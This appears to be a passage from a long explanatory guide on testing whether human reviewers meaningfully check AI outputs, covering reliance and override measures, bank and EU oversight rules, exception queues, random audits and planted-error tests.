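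Suppose a reviewer starts out wrong in 100 cases where the AI is right and switches to the AI's answer in 70 of them, so relative AI reliance is 70%. In another 50 cases, the reviewer starts out right and the AI is wrong. The reviewer keeps the right answer in 20 of these, so relative self-reliance is 40%. Overall, seeing the AI's answers corrected 70 wrong decisions and made 30 right ones wrong.

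With both ratios, an organization can weigh a remedy's benefits against its harms. A stern warning about AI errors might raise relative self-reliance from 40% to 80%, saving 20 of the 30 spoiled decisions. If it also lowered relative AI reliance from 70% to 40%, the reviewer would lose 30 good corrections and make 10 fewer correct decisions overall. The warning would still look like a success if the organization measured only overreliance.

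Calculating these ratios requires more data than many studies and workplaces collect. The pathology experiment's counts of improved and spoiled estimates, for example, are not enough to calculate either ratio, because they leave out the cases in which the pathologists kept their first answer. Schoeffer and colleagues also point out that in many real decisions people don't give their own answer before seeing the AI's, and that people who are asked to do so may become attached to their answer.

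The ratios also leave out cases in which the reviewer and the AI start with the same wrong answer. A reviewer could score 100% on both ratios and still miss many errors, particularly if they learned the job from the AI's past outputs. The catch rate includes those errors, so it is still needed.

Agreement between people and an AI is even less informative. If a doctor and an AI each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time, and make their mistakes independently, they will agree in 82% of cases even if neither sees the other's answer. Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, in *Under what influence* (2026), therefore measure influence, meaning how far an AI's output changes a person's mind. One of their simpler measures is the number of decisions people changed after seeing the AI's recommendations, divided by the number of recommendations given.

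The researchers applied their measures to four medical studies with 330 practitioners and more than 15,000 decisions. Doctors and AI agreed in up to 81% of cases, but the AI's influence varied greatly. It was greatest for X-rays, at 0.27 on their influence index. For MRI scans, the main problem was that doctors stuck to their own first answers. The ratio of the odds of wrongly keeping their own answer to the odds of rightly switching to the AI's was 6.94, where 1 would mean that the two were equally common. A campaign against automation bias would probably have done harm among those doctors, because they were already ignoring too much good advice.

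An AI used as a safety check may justify its cost by changing one decision in 10,000, if that decision would have killed someone. For this use, Campagner and colleagues go too far when they argue that an AI is useless if nobody relies on it or finds it influential. Influence can also be harmful, as in the coin-flip trial, so measures of reliance and influence are useful only when someone also checks whether the changed decisions were better.

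### What US bank supervisors ask

US bank supervisors worried about overrides long before generative AI. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 1997), which supervises national banks, told banks that used credit scores to review how overridden cases turned out. It listed "excessive overrides" among the problems its examiners had found. Fairness was one reason for concern. In American Banker's *OCC Bulletin Cautions Bankers About Applying Credit Scoring Models*, OCC official Wayne Rushton explained that frequent overrides could mean a bank applied its lending criteria unevenly. He accepted that a bank might override scores to expand one kind of lending, provided it did so fairly.

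The 2011 guidance, known as SR 11-7, went further by asking banks to examine the reasons for overrides and track how they performed. According to the guidance, a high override rate, or overrides that consistently improved on the model's results, was often a sign that the model needed revision. The passage doesn't warn about a low rate. That omission made sense when the main worry was a bad model, but the passage offers little help with complacent reviewers.

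On April 17, 2026, the three federal bank regulators replaced SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) no longer mentions overrides, but it still recommends comparing a model's outputs with real outcomes. It also still recommends "effective challenge" by experts with enough independence and standing to change things. The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for failing to follow it, but they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), issued the same day, also withdrew the 1997 guidance on credit scores.

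The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, so it covers a conventional model that scores loan applicants but not a language model that writes the credit memo. In November 2026 the OCC partly filled this gap with a framework for its examiners, which it announced in the bulletin *Super Intelligence* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the US government's new term for what it used to call artificial intelligence, and doesn't imply that a system surpasses people.

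The OCC's framework (2026) bases the need for control on the consequences of failure, not on technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps with internal drafts. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework distinguishes approval before an output takes effect from active monitoring by someone with the practical ability to intervene. It also suggests monitoring both average performance and rare events that could do serious harm. It sets no new requirements for banks.

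A US bank could therefore stop tracking overrides without breaching any of this guidance. That would be unwise, because the bank will want evidence of whether human review works before an examiner asks for it.

### What EU law asks

The EU's AI Act addresses automation bias by name. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output, and disregard, override or reverse that output. High-risk uses include screening job applicants and assessing individuals' creditworthiness.

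Article 26 requires organizations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, to monitor how the systems operate, and to keep the automatically generated logs for at least six months. Those logs need not include the reviewer's reasons, and six months is too short to learn whether most loans were repaid. An organization that wants to evaluate its overrides will have to record more and keep those records longer, within the limits of data-protection law.

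The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed these duties from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, it postponed them from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028. The Act sets no minimum override frequency or catch rate. A provider could nominally comply by adding an override button and a warning about automation bias, but neither would be evidence that anyone catches errors.

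A different EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already applies. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include explicit consent, but the organization must then usually let the person get human intervention and contest the decision.

An organization can't avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having an employee routinely apply the AI's output without influencing the result. The EU data-protection authorities' 2018 guidelines on automated decisions require meaningful oversight by someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data.

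The EU's Court of Justice took a similar view of lending in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. The agency calculated credit scores that banks used to make loan decisions. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. The Court of Justice ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. In effect, the rarity of overrides helped show that the score had decided whether applicants got loans.

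A low override frequency doesn't prove that reviewers are deferring to the AI, because they should seldom change the output of a very accurate one. Occasional overrides don't prove that reviewers are exercising judgment either, since they could be changing a few outputs at random. When an AI scores applicants, for example, better evidence of meaningful involvement would be that reviewers opened the applicant's file, had time to read it, could reverse the result without a manager's permission, and reversed it when the file contradicted the score.

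## What exception queues show and hide

Override frequency covers only the outputs that people see, and in many organizations people see very few. The AI settles most cases there by itself, and the rest go to an exception queue. The queue's figures can reveal signs of complacency or trust decay, but they leave out the AI's most confident errors, because those never reach the queue.

### How a case enters and leaves the queue

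A travel insurer's AI might handle 1,200 claims a day and pay or refuse 1,080 of them without human involvement. The other 120 enter the exception queue. Most enter because of low confidence, meaning the AI estimates a more than 15% chance that it is wrong. Some enter because of a rule, such as one requiring a person to handle every claim involving a death. Others exceed a $5,000 limit or get different answers from two models. People can add cases too. A customer may complain about a refusal, or a phone agent may notice something odd about a claim the AI has already paid and refer it to a reviewer.

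A customer claims $900 for a stolen camera. The AI recommends payment, but the receipt is dated after the theft, so the estimated chance of error is 22% and the claim enters the queue on Monday morning. On Tuesday a reviewer spends eight minutes on it and asks the customer about the date. On Wednesday the customer explains that the receipt is a reprint and sends a bank statement showing the original purchase. The reviewer spends another four minutes checking this and approves the payment that evening. The case is open for two and a half days, takes 12 minutes of work and ends with the payment the AI recommended.

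### What each measure suggests

| Measure | What it counts | Possible sign of complacency | Possible sign of trust decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflow | Cases entering per day | Falls because staff refer fewer | Rises because staff and customers question more outputs |
| Backlog | Cases open at one moment | Shrinks with no extra staff and no drop in inflow | Grows because reviewers redo the AI's work |
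| Age | Time since each open case entered | Many old, difficult cases close on the same day | Simple cases wait for second opinions |
| Time per case | Minutes of work, including later corrections | Falls even for difficult cases | Rises for cases that the AI nearly always gets right |
| Share changed | Cases closed with a different answer from the AI's | Falls although the AI has not improved | Rises, and many of the changes are wrong |
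| Share returned to the AI's answer | Cases closed with the answer the AI proposed | Rises although the AI has not improved | Falls although the AI has not got worse |
| Staff referrals | Cases that an employee sent, not the system | Fall to almost none | Rise, and most prove unfounded |

The share of queued claims in which reviewers change the AI's answer and the share in which they accept it need not add up to 100%. The insurer's reviewers might change 25% and accept 65%. The other 10% might be claims that customers withdrew, or claims with no single AI answer because the models disagreed.

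The system queues the cases that the AI is most likely to get wrong, so reviewers should end up changing a much larger share of queued cases than of all outputs. Comparing the share they change with the AI's calibrated scores, as described earlier for overrides, can show whether they are missing errors.

Staff referrals are especially informative because someone has to doubt an output that the AI had rated as high-confidence. If employees referred 12 claims a week last year and refer none now, either the AI has stopped making noticeable mistakes or employees have stopped noticing them.

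All these measures can also change for reasons unrelated to trust. Block, the company behind the payment service Cash App, had a backlog of about 18,000 money-laundering alerts in 2018 and more than 169,000 by 2020. According to the New York State Department of Financial Services' *Consent Order* (2025), Block had failed to predict how many alerts its new customers would generate, and new monitoring tools added more. Between February 2021 and September 2022, alerts waited an average of 70 days before an investigation began, although Block's own procedures gave analysts 60 days to finish reviewing an alert and recommend whether to report it.

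Average time per case is misleading if it leaves out later corrections. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model a team that needs an hour on average to do a task by hand. With AI, checking a draft takes half an hour, but 15% of drafts contain errors that the check misses and that later need long repairs. Including repairs, a task takes 51 minutes on average with AI. But if there is enough work to keep the manual team busy half the time, their formula gives an average wait of 42 minutes with AI and 33 without, because the occasional long repair delays every task behind it. In this example, AI shortens the wait only if the manual team would be busy more than about 76% of the time.

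### Little's law and the reviewers' day

Backlog, inflow and waiting time are linked by a formula that John Little proved in 1961:

L = λ × W,

where L is the average number of open cases, λ is the number that arrive per day and W is the average number of days a case stays open. If 120 claims arrive each day and stay open for 2.5 days, 300 are open at any time. Any two of the figures give the third, as *Three Other Models of Computer System Performance* (2019) illustrates with an office that receives 200 expense requests a day and has 10,000 pending. The average request there takes 50 days.

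The law is therefore useful for checking a dashboard. If the insurer's dashboard reports 120 arrivals a day, 300 open claims and an average of one day to close a claim, the figures are inconsistent, because that arrival rate and closing time imply only 120 open claims. The average may include only closed claims, while the other 180 remain untouched. The law describes averages over a period, so a backlog that grew sharply during the period can also cause a mismatch.

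Little's law doesn't show whether reviewers have enough time to spend on each claim. The insurer's six reviewers each work on claims for seven hours a day, or 2,520 minutes in all. They can spend 21 minutes on each claim if 120 arrive a day, 12 minutes if 210 arrive, and 8.4 minutes if 300 arrive.

If a proper review takes 12 minutes, the team can review 210 claims a day. If 300 arrive, the backlog grows by 90 each working day. After 20 working days it has grown by 1,800, and a new claim waits almost nine working days longer before anyone opens it. Even 210 arrivals a day would be too many, because more claims arrive on some days than on others and the team would have no spare time to catch up. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, waiting time is proportional to ρ/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of the team's time in use. That factor rises from 4 when the team is 80% busy to 19 when it is 95% busy.

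### When clearing the queue becomes the goal

A reviewer with too many cases can usually close one fastest by accepting the AI's answer, since changing it means finding evidence and writing down a reason. In a queue of fraud alerts, it may instead be fastest to decide that nothing is wrong, because that avoids writing a report. Both choices shrink the backlog and improve the figures on the dashboard.

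The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase had more than 100,000 unreviewed money-laundering alerts by late 2021. It hired over a thousand contractors to "burn through" them and told its regulator in April 2022 that the backlog was gone. According to the New York State Department of Financial Services' *Consent Order* (2023), three of the contracting firms had cleared about 73,000 alerts, and more than half of those that auditors later sampled failed a quality check. For one firm, 96% of 186 sampled alerts of one type failed. Coinbase decided to review about 52,000 alerts again. A manager who watched only the backlog would have counted the exercise as a success. A failed quality check doesn't always mean a wrong decision, though, and time pressure was not the only cause of the failures, because training was poor and supervision weak.

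Reviewers can also cut corners for good reasons. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, a reviewer should check an output only if its chance of being wrong is above

π* = θ/(κ × K),

where θ is what an hour of review costs in delays to other cases, K is the loss from a missed error and κ is how quickly review removes risk. Say a missed error costs $1,000 and five minutes of review removes about 63% of the remaining risk, which makes κ 12 per hour. If an hour of review causes $120 of delay, the reviewer should skip outputs with less than a 1% chance of being wrong. If a long queue raises that cost to $600, the cut-off becomes 5%. An output with a 15% chance of being wrong then deserves five and a half minutes instead of thirteen and a half, and its remaining risk after review is 5% instead of 1%.

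When Bartolucci and Vivo made risky outputs more common in a simulation, the queue grew more congested and the cut-off rose from about 11% to 33%, so reviewers let more risky outputs through just when there were more of them. The simulation used assumed numbers, not observations of real reviewers, but it suggests that hurried checking can look like complacency when the problem is a lack of reviewers, which training would not fix.

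Managers can also shorten a queue by raising the threshold for entering it. U.S. Bank did something similar with its money-laundering alerts, according to *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) by FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime agency. The bank's monitoring software ran 22 preset searches, and the bank capped the number of alerts from the six that produced the most. The caps let it employ fewer investigators. As late as 2012, it had 30 investigators and more than $340 billion in assets. An employee's notes described the number of alerts worked as "based solely on staffing levels". Inflow, backlog and age could all have looked healthy in such a queue, because the bank had set the inflow to suit its staff.

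It can be reasonable to set a threshold partly by capacity, as OCBC also does, because swamped reviewers may catch less. *Operating Imperfect AI* (Wang and Rachev, 2026) proves that in its model the best threshold rises with the backlog, since every case sent to people delays the others, and falls as the AI becomes less reliable. These two effects can conflict when the AI develops a fault, because more cases need human review just when the queue is longest. If workload and unreliability are both high enough, no threshold keeps the system both safe and stable, and the organization needs more reviewers or fewer cases.

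Some designs would adjust the threshold automatically. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) describes a system that accepts a higher error rate when reviewers are short of time. It still guarantees a limit on errors, but one looser than the organization chose, so a named manager should have to approve the change. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) instead makes review capacity an explicit rule and sends submissions above an allowance through a separate route that puts an extra burden on the submitter. That route includes an identity check, and if the check is too slow, a second queue forms in front of it.

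### Confident errors outside the queue

An AI system that answers some cases and leaves the rest to people makes what researchers call selective predictions. The basic principle is Chow's rule, which *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026) summarizes as predicting only when confidence is high enough. Coverage is the share of all cases that the AI settles itself. Selective risk is its average loss on those cases, which is the same as its error rate on them if every error counts equally.

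Lower coverage usually means lower risk, because the AI leaves the cases it is least certain about to people. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) let an image classifier decline about 40% of images from the ImageNet collection. They could then guarantee, with 99.9% probability, that the correct label would be missing from the classifier's five best guesses for no more than 2% of the remaining images.

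*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two ways to balance coverage and risk. An organization can set the highest risk it will accept and automate as many cases as that limit allows, or it can set the coverage and minimize the risk. The first may require more reviewers than the organization has. The second lets it match the size of the queue to its staff, as U.S. Bank did, but is dangerous if nobody measures the resulting risk.

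The invented figures below show the trade-off after the insurer has grown to 3,000 claims a day. Its AI gets 4% of them wrong, or 120. The six reviewers have a combined 2,520 minutes a day, which they divide among however many claims enter the queue.

| Claims in queue | Coverage | Selective risk | Errors outside queue | Minutes per queued claim | Catch rate in queue | Errors missed in queue | All missed errors |
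|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 90% | 1.0% | 28 | 8.4 | 50% | 46 | 74 |
| 210 | 93% | 1.6% | 46 | 12 | 80% | 15 | 61 |
| 120 | 96% | 2.5% | 72 | 21 | 85% | 7 | 79 |

Cutting the queue from 300 claims to 210 makes the insurer safer because reviewers then have time to check properly, but cutting it to 120 makes the insurer less safe than it was at 300. A manager who studied only the queue would still prefer 120, because reviewers would have the most time for each claim, catch the largest share of the errors in the queue and miss only seven a day. That manager would not see the other 72 errors missed each day, which would be in claims that nobody opened.

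Better reviewing cannot solve this. Even if reviewers caught every error in a queue of 300 claims, the insurer would still miss 28 of the day's 120 errors, so it could catch no more than 77% of them. With a queue of only 120 claims, the limit is 40%.

Confident errors can also multiply without any change in the queue. If an airline redesigns its cancellation notices, the AI might misread the new ones with the same high confidence as before. Wang and Rachev model this as a period in which the same risk score carries a higher actual chance of error. The first sign may be a complaint from a customer whose claim the AI wrongly refused, but customers it wrongly paid have no reason to complain. In RTInsights' *When the Monitoring AI Is Usually Right, Your Team Stops Watching* (2026), the consultant Leigh Coney notes that one department often runs the queue while another bears the losses, so neither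 has a record of the decision that went wrong.

### Sampling the cases that nobody reviewed

The remedy is to have people properly decide a random sample of the cases that the AI settled. Coney recommends doing this on a fixed schedule, with auditors who don't work on the live queue and who judge the source material as if the system had given no answer.

If the insurer sampled 20 automatically settled claims a day at 12 minutes each, it would use almost a tenth of its reviewers' time. After 20 working days it would have checked 400 claims. If seven had been settled wrongly, the estimated risk would be 1.75%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.7% to 3.6%. This interval is too wide to distinguish the 1.6% risk in the table from the 2.5%. A year of samples with the same error rate would narrow it to about 1.4% to 2.1%. Sampling expensive claims more heavily would help find costly errors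 sooner, but the insurer would need to correct for this when estimating the overall rate.

A test that takes less work is to sample cases that just missed the queue. U.S. Bank did this from 2007 to 2012, and in November 2011 its staff reported that, on average, half of the transactions they had examined in the past year led to a suspicious activity report to the government. Some employees wanted to lower the thresholds, but the bank stopped the testing instead. It later reviewed part of the period and filed 1,528 late reports on more than $318 million of suspicious activity that its restrictions on alerts had hidden. Such a test shows whether a threshold is too high, but it finds few of the errors a system makes with high confidence, because those lie far from the threshold. Finding them requires a sample from all automatically settled cases.

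The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses random selection in a live benefits queue. New claimants of Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit, can ask for an advance, and a machine-learning model flags requests that may be fraudulent. According to DWP's *UC Advances model fairness assessment* (2025), employees receive a mix of high-risk requests and requests from a control group. They see no risk rating and don't know whether the model generated the referral. The department can therefore compare the two groups without the score influencing employees' judgments. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* reports that in 2024/25 the model was about three times as effective as the random sample at identifying fraud risk.

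A queue can have three times the fraud rate of a random sample and still contain little of the fraud. If the model flagged 2% of requests, its queue would hold only 6% of the fraudulent ones. Over three years, staff rejected about 7,000 requests that the model had flagged, which directly saved less than £5 million, according to Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* In 2024/25 alone, DWP paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion. The 7,000 rejections don't show how much fraud the model missed. The control group can help estimate that, but only for fraud that employees recognize.

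This limitation applies to any audit. If the insurer's true selective risk is 1.6% and its auditors catch only 60% of the errors in the claims they review, they will report about 1%. They are likely to miss some errors because more than 98 of every 100 claims they open will be correct.

Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, propose sampling for a different purpose, to keep operators alert. They cite a 2023 industry report that cybersecurity teams receive an average of 4,484 alerts a day and cannot act on 67% of them. Their example is a submarine technician who watches for cyberattacks while doing other demanding work. The proposed system would estimate the crew's workload from data such as the submarine's depth and the number of nearby vessels. As the workload rose, the AI would settle more low-value alerts by itself.

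Conklin and colleagues recognize that this could teach the technician to approve whatever the AI decides. They therefore require the system to record every case it handles automatically for later audit, and to make the technician periodically review a sample of cases. They hope these forced reviews will work like the changing reliability in the flight simulation, which made people better at catching the computer's misses. The proposal has no results yet, and they call its central claim, that such data can predict when people review less well, a hypothesis. If the AI is usually right, forced reviews will mostly show the technician more correct decisions, which might strengthen the habit of approving them.

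## Testing reviewers with planted errors

To test a reviewer with planted errors, a tester puts outputs they know to be wrong into the reviewer's ordinary work and records how many the reviewer catches. This gives a direct estimate of the catch rate and avoids two problems with rechecking a random sample of accepted outputs: auditors spend most of their time on correct outputs, and they can overlook the same errors as the reviewers.

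Planting errors saves the most time when the AI makes few errors of its own. If 1% of outputs are wrong and a proper check takes 12 minutes, auditors would need about 1,200 hours to find 60 real errors, even if they recognized every one. Reviewing 60 planted errors takes 12 hours, plus the time to prepare them.

*On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) describes such tests as an alternative to checklists for showing that a company meets the oversight duties in the EU's AI Act. *Human review*, guidance from the UK's data-protection regulator (the ICO), lists "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information as an option to consider, but it expects organizations to log overrides and the reasons for them.

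### Preparing and running a test

Imagine a lender whose AI summarizes loan applications. Reviewers compare each summary with the applicant's payslips and bank statements, and handle 2,000 a month.

The tester starts by choosing realistic errors, ideally ones the lender's own AI has made. If the AI once counted a quarterly bonus as monthly income, the tester can create a similar application with the same mistake. Complaints and corrected decisions are convenient sources, but they contain only errors that somebody noticed. Errors that auditors found in accepted summaries are more valuable because reviewers have missed them.

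Some of the planted errors should be omissions, such as a summary that leaves out the applicant's second loan. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewers. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were deletions. Human reviewers may miss different kinds of errors, but a test made up only of wrong figures could not show whether they miss omissions.

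The planted case must look like any other. When Evans and colleagues added mammograms with known results to a hospital's screening work, they gave the images fictitious names, birth dates and record numbers. None of the 14 radiologists reported recognizing a planted image. The lender would need to create a complete file for each invented applicant and send it to a reviewer at a random time through the usual software. A summary that the AI got wrong is better than a correct one that a colleague has altered, because the altered sentence may stand out.

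A planted case must not cause harm, whatever the reviewer decides. Evans and colleagues prevented their planted cases from being officially interpreted, and told a radiologist that a case was planted only if the radiologist tried to file a final abnormal report. The lender's software should likewise stop any payment or letter that a planted case would trigger. It should also exclude planted cases from the override figures and the AI's training data, so somebody outside the team has to keep a list of them.

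The tester should count an error as caught only if the reviewer identifies it. A reviewer who only corrects spelling, or rejects a loan for an unrelated reason, has missed the error. Also planting some correct outputs, as Evans and colleagues did, helps measure the false override rate.

Finally, the tester tells reviewers what they missed and asks why. American Banker describes proposals for banks by the consultant Leigh Coney, who suggests sharing the results anonymously with the whole team. Coney also suggests having reviewers rate their confidence before and after checking, because high confidence with low accuracy is a sign of complacency.

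### Threat image projection at airports

Airports have long tested baggage screeners with threat image projection (TIP). Many countries require it, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). The software adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag, typically in 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns immediately whether it was fake. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the fake image. Otherwise, staff inspect the bag. EU rules require extra training for screeners who score below a threshold.

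The best evidence that TIP scores reflect how well screeners find real threats comes from Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. They analysed about 1.2 million projected threats that 728 screeners saw at a European airport over four years, along with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners found the item in 79% of these tests. Each additional standard deviation in a screener's TIP score was associated with nearly 50% higher odds of finding the item.

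The scores were better for comparing screeners than for estimating how many real threats they would find. Screeners detected a larger share of the projected threats than of the real items, so Buser and colleagues warn against assuming that a screener who scores 90% would find 90% of actual threats. The study also can't show whether TIP made screeners more vigilant, because it had no comparison group working without TIP.

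Judging an individual takes many tests. Reliability is the share of the variation in people's scores that reflects real differences between them and not luck. About 100 projected threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, enough for a first indication. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 if the score has consequences for the person. If a test has reliability r, a test k times as long has reliability

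k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

Doubling the number of threats from 100 to 200 therefore raises reliability from 0.7 to about 0.82. But as the airport's average score rose over the four years, screeners became harder to tell apart. In the last six months, a reliability of 0.8 required 324 threats, and only 18% of screeners had seen that many.

### How many planted errors are enough

Suppose the lender plants 60 errors in a quarter and its reviewers catch 42. The estimated catch rate is 70%, but another 60 errors might have given a different result. A common way to calculate the uncertainty is the Wilson interval:

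(p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))) / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the share caught, n is the number planted and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.7 and n = 60, the interval runs from about 57% to 80%.

If reviewers catch 36 of 60 errors the next quarter, the catch rate seems to have fallen from 70% to 60%. But the 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of 27 points to a rise of 7, so the catch rate may not have fallen at all. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from p₁ to p₂, the lender needs roughly

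n = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

planted errors in each quarter. The table shows the result for a team that starts at 70%.

| Catch rate falls to | Planted errors needed per quarter |
|---|---|
| 60% | about 350 |
| 50% | about 90 |
| 45% | about 60 |

A test with 60 errors a quarter can therefore detect a collapse in checking but will often miss a gradual decline. Comparing whole years, with 240 errors in each, would usually reveal a fall of about 12 percentage points.

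These figures describe the team as a whole. If ten reviewers see six planted errors each, one who catches four has a catch rate somewhere between 30% and 90%, which is too wide a range to justify disciplining anyone. The calculation also assumes the errors are independent. Planting sixty copies of the same income mistake would mostly measure whether reviewers notice that mistake.

### Reading catch rate and override frequency together

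Override frequency falls both when the AI improves and when reviewers become complacent. The catch rate on planted errors can usually distinguish the two. When override frequency rises, the false override rate, measured by auditing overrides or planting correct outputs, helps explain why.

| Override frequency | Catch rate | False override rate | Likely explanation | What to check next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
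| Down | Steady | Steady | Better AI or easier cases | Error rates for each type of case |
| Down | Down | Steady or down | Complacency or too little time | Workload and review times |
| Up | Steady | Up | Trust decay | Which correct outputs reviewers reject, and why |
| Up | Steady | Steady | Worse AI or harder cases | Recent changes to the AI or the caseload |
| Steady | Down | Steady | Worse AI and complacency together | A random sample of accepted outputs |

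The last row is the most dangerous, because a manager who watched only overrides would see nothing unusual. In every row, "steady" should apply only if the test was large enough to detect a change that matters.

Two changes can also happen at once. Overrides might fall from 5.9% to 2% of outputs while the catch rate falls from 80% to 50%. The table suggests complacency, but the AI may have improved too. To find out, the lender can estimate the AI's error rate, e, from

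e = o × s / d,

where o is the override frequency, s is the share of overrides that are right and d is the catch rate. If half of the overrides are right, the error rate is 2% × 0.5 / 0.5, or 2%. Reviewers miss half of those errors, so 1% of all outputs are uncaught errors. If the AI's error rate was 5% before, that is the same share as when reviewers caught 80%. The lender is no less safe than before, but complacency has cancelled the benefit of the better AI.

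This estimate depends on planted errors being as hard to catch as real ones. If reviewers caught 80% of the planted errors but only 50% of the real ones, the lender would estimate that 0.25% of outputs were uncaught errors, a quarter of the true figure.

### Fake-looking errors and wary staff

Airport tests suggest that flaws in planted material can be tolerable. A bomb projected into an X-ray image may seem to pass through the heel of a shoe or lie at an odd angle to the other items in the tray. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025), 83 screeners searched 600 such images, with and without the projected threats. Odd angles made threats easier to find, but objects passing through each other had no detectable effect. The researchers estimate that without the odd angles, which affected about one image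 in six, screeners at the airport would have missed 12.8% of projected threats instead of 11.7%.

Planted errors in AI text could be more or less obvious than real ones. The lender can check by comparing the catch rate for planted errors with the rate an audit finds for real ones. Planted errors that are somewhat too easy to catch can still reveal a trend, as long as their difficulty stays the same.

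Scores on planted errors may change over time because people can learn to recognize the tests. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, screeners' scores rose over four years, and the researchers couldn't tell how much of the rise came from skill rather than familiarity with the fake threat images. The airport replaced at least 10% of the images each year. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing more of the easy ones when the average score approaches 90%. They also warn that screeners may assume a bag is safe once the system indicates that it contains no fake threat, so they want airports to keep running covert tests with real objects. A loan reviewer who has just found a planted error might relax in the same way if they expect only one per batch.

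Staff may also feel policed, especially if the scores affect their pay, as they do at some airports. Telling reviewers that tests take place, but not when, is fairer than keeping the tests secret. ThinkTech's *Overreliance on AI* cautions that people who know about a test may not behave normally, and that blind checks are more reliable but harder to run. The mammogram study suggests that a general warning doesn't always distort the results. All the radiologists had consented to take part, yet they missed far more cancers in their daily work than in a later session that was obviously a test.

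The hardest objection to answer is that planting errors makes errors more common, which can itself make people more alert. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) reports two laboratory experiments in which volunteers searched images for letters or simulated tumours. One arrangement gave each image to two people. The other gave each image to one person, who also saw many extra images with targets, which raised the share of images containing a target from 4% to 44%.

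With simulated tumours, people found more targets in the second arrangement than in the first but also raised more false alarms, and they were about equally good in both at telling the two kinds of image apart. In the letter experiment, people searched for an average of 23 seconds before answering that no target was present in the second arrangement, compared with 14 seconds in the first. The arrangements differed in more than the number of targets, so the extra targets may not fully explain these results. Still, a lender that planted far more errors than its reviewers usually see would probably measure a catch rate higher than their usual one.

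A small number of planted errors should distort behaviour much less. Evans and colleagues raised the share of mammograms with cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%. If the lender's AI gets 5% of 6,000 summaries wrong in a quarter, adding 60 planted errors would raise the share of wrong summaries to 5.9%, while adding 350 would raise it to 10.2%. Planting more errors makes the test more precise but also more likely to change how reviewers behave. Planting errors all the time partly solves this problem, because any extra alertness then becomes part of normal work. If the lender tests for one quarter and then stops, it can't assume that reviewers will keep catching the same share of errors.

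### Tests with AI outputs

Researchers have used the method with AI outputs mainly in simulations. PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarizes a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, in which 20 primary care doctors reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four drafts contained errors, and the doctors missed about two-thirds of them on average. That figure depends heavily on which errors the researchers chose, because only four drafts were wrong. The doctors also weren't answering real patients.

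Reviewers' confidence may be a poor substitute for such tests. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study in which 36 people supervised a coding agent. They were confident but missed defects that caused no visible failure, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence about the specific change. This supports Coney's idea of comparing reviewers' confidence with their accuracy.

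*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes most research on overseeing AI as either conceptual or limited to controlled studies of mostly artificial tasks. Planting errors in AI outputs is still only a proposal for banks, and American Banker reports no results from any bank that has tried it. The airport and hospital studies are good evidence that hidden tests can measure how well people check, but not that such tests would make loan officers catch more AI errors. A bank could find out by planting errors in the AI outputs that randomly chosen teams review, then having auditors compare how many real errors those teams and the other teams miss.

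## Asking after the fact what would have been done without AI

Planted errors can show whether a reviewer notices mistakes with known right answers, but not whether an AI swayed decisions without making a clear mistake. The people who made those decisions don't reliably report the AI's influence either. In the coin-flip trial, for example, few analysts mentioned the agent when they explained choices it had influenced.

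After decisions are final, an organization can use a counterfactual review to look for the AI's influence on them. In a meeting or written exercise, people work out what the organization would have decided without the AI, then compare that with what it did decide.

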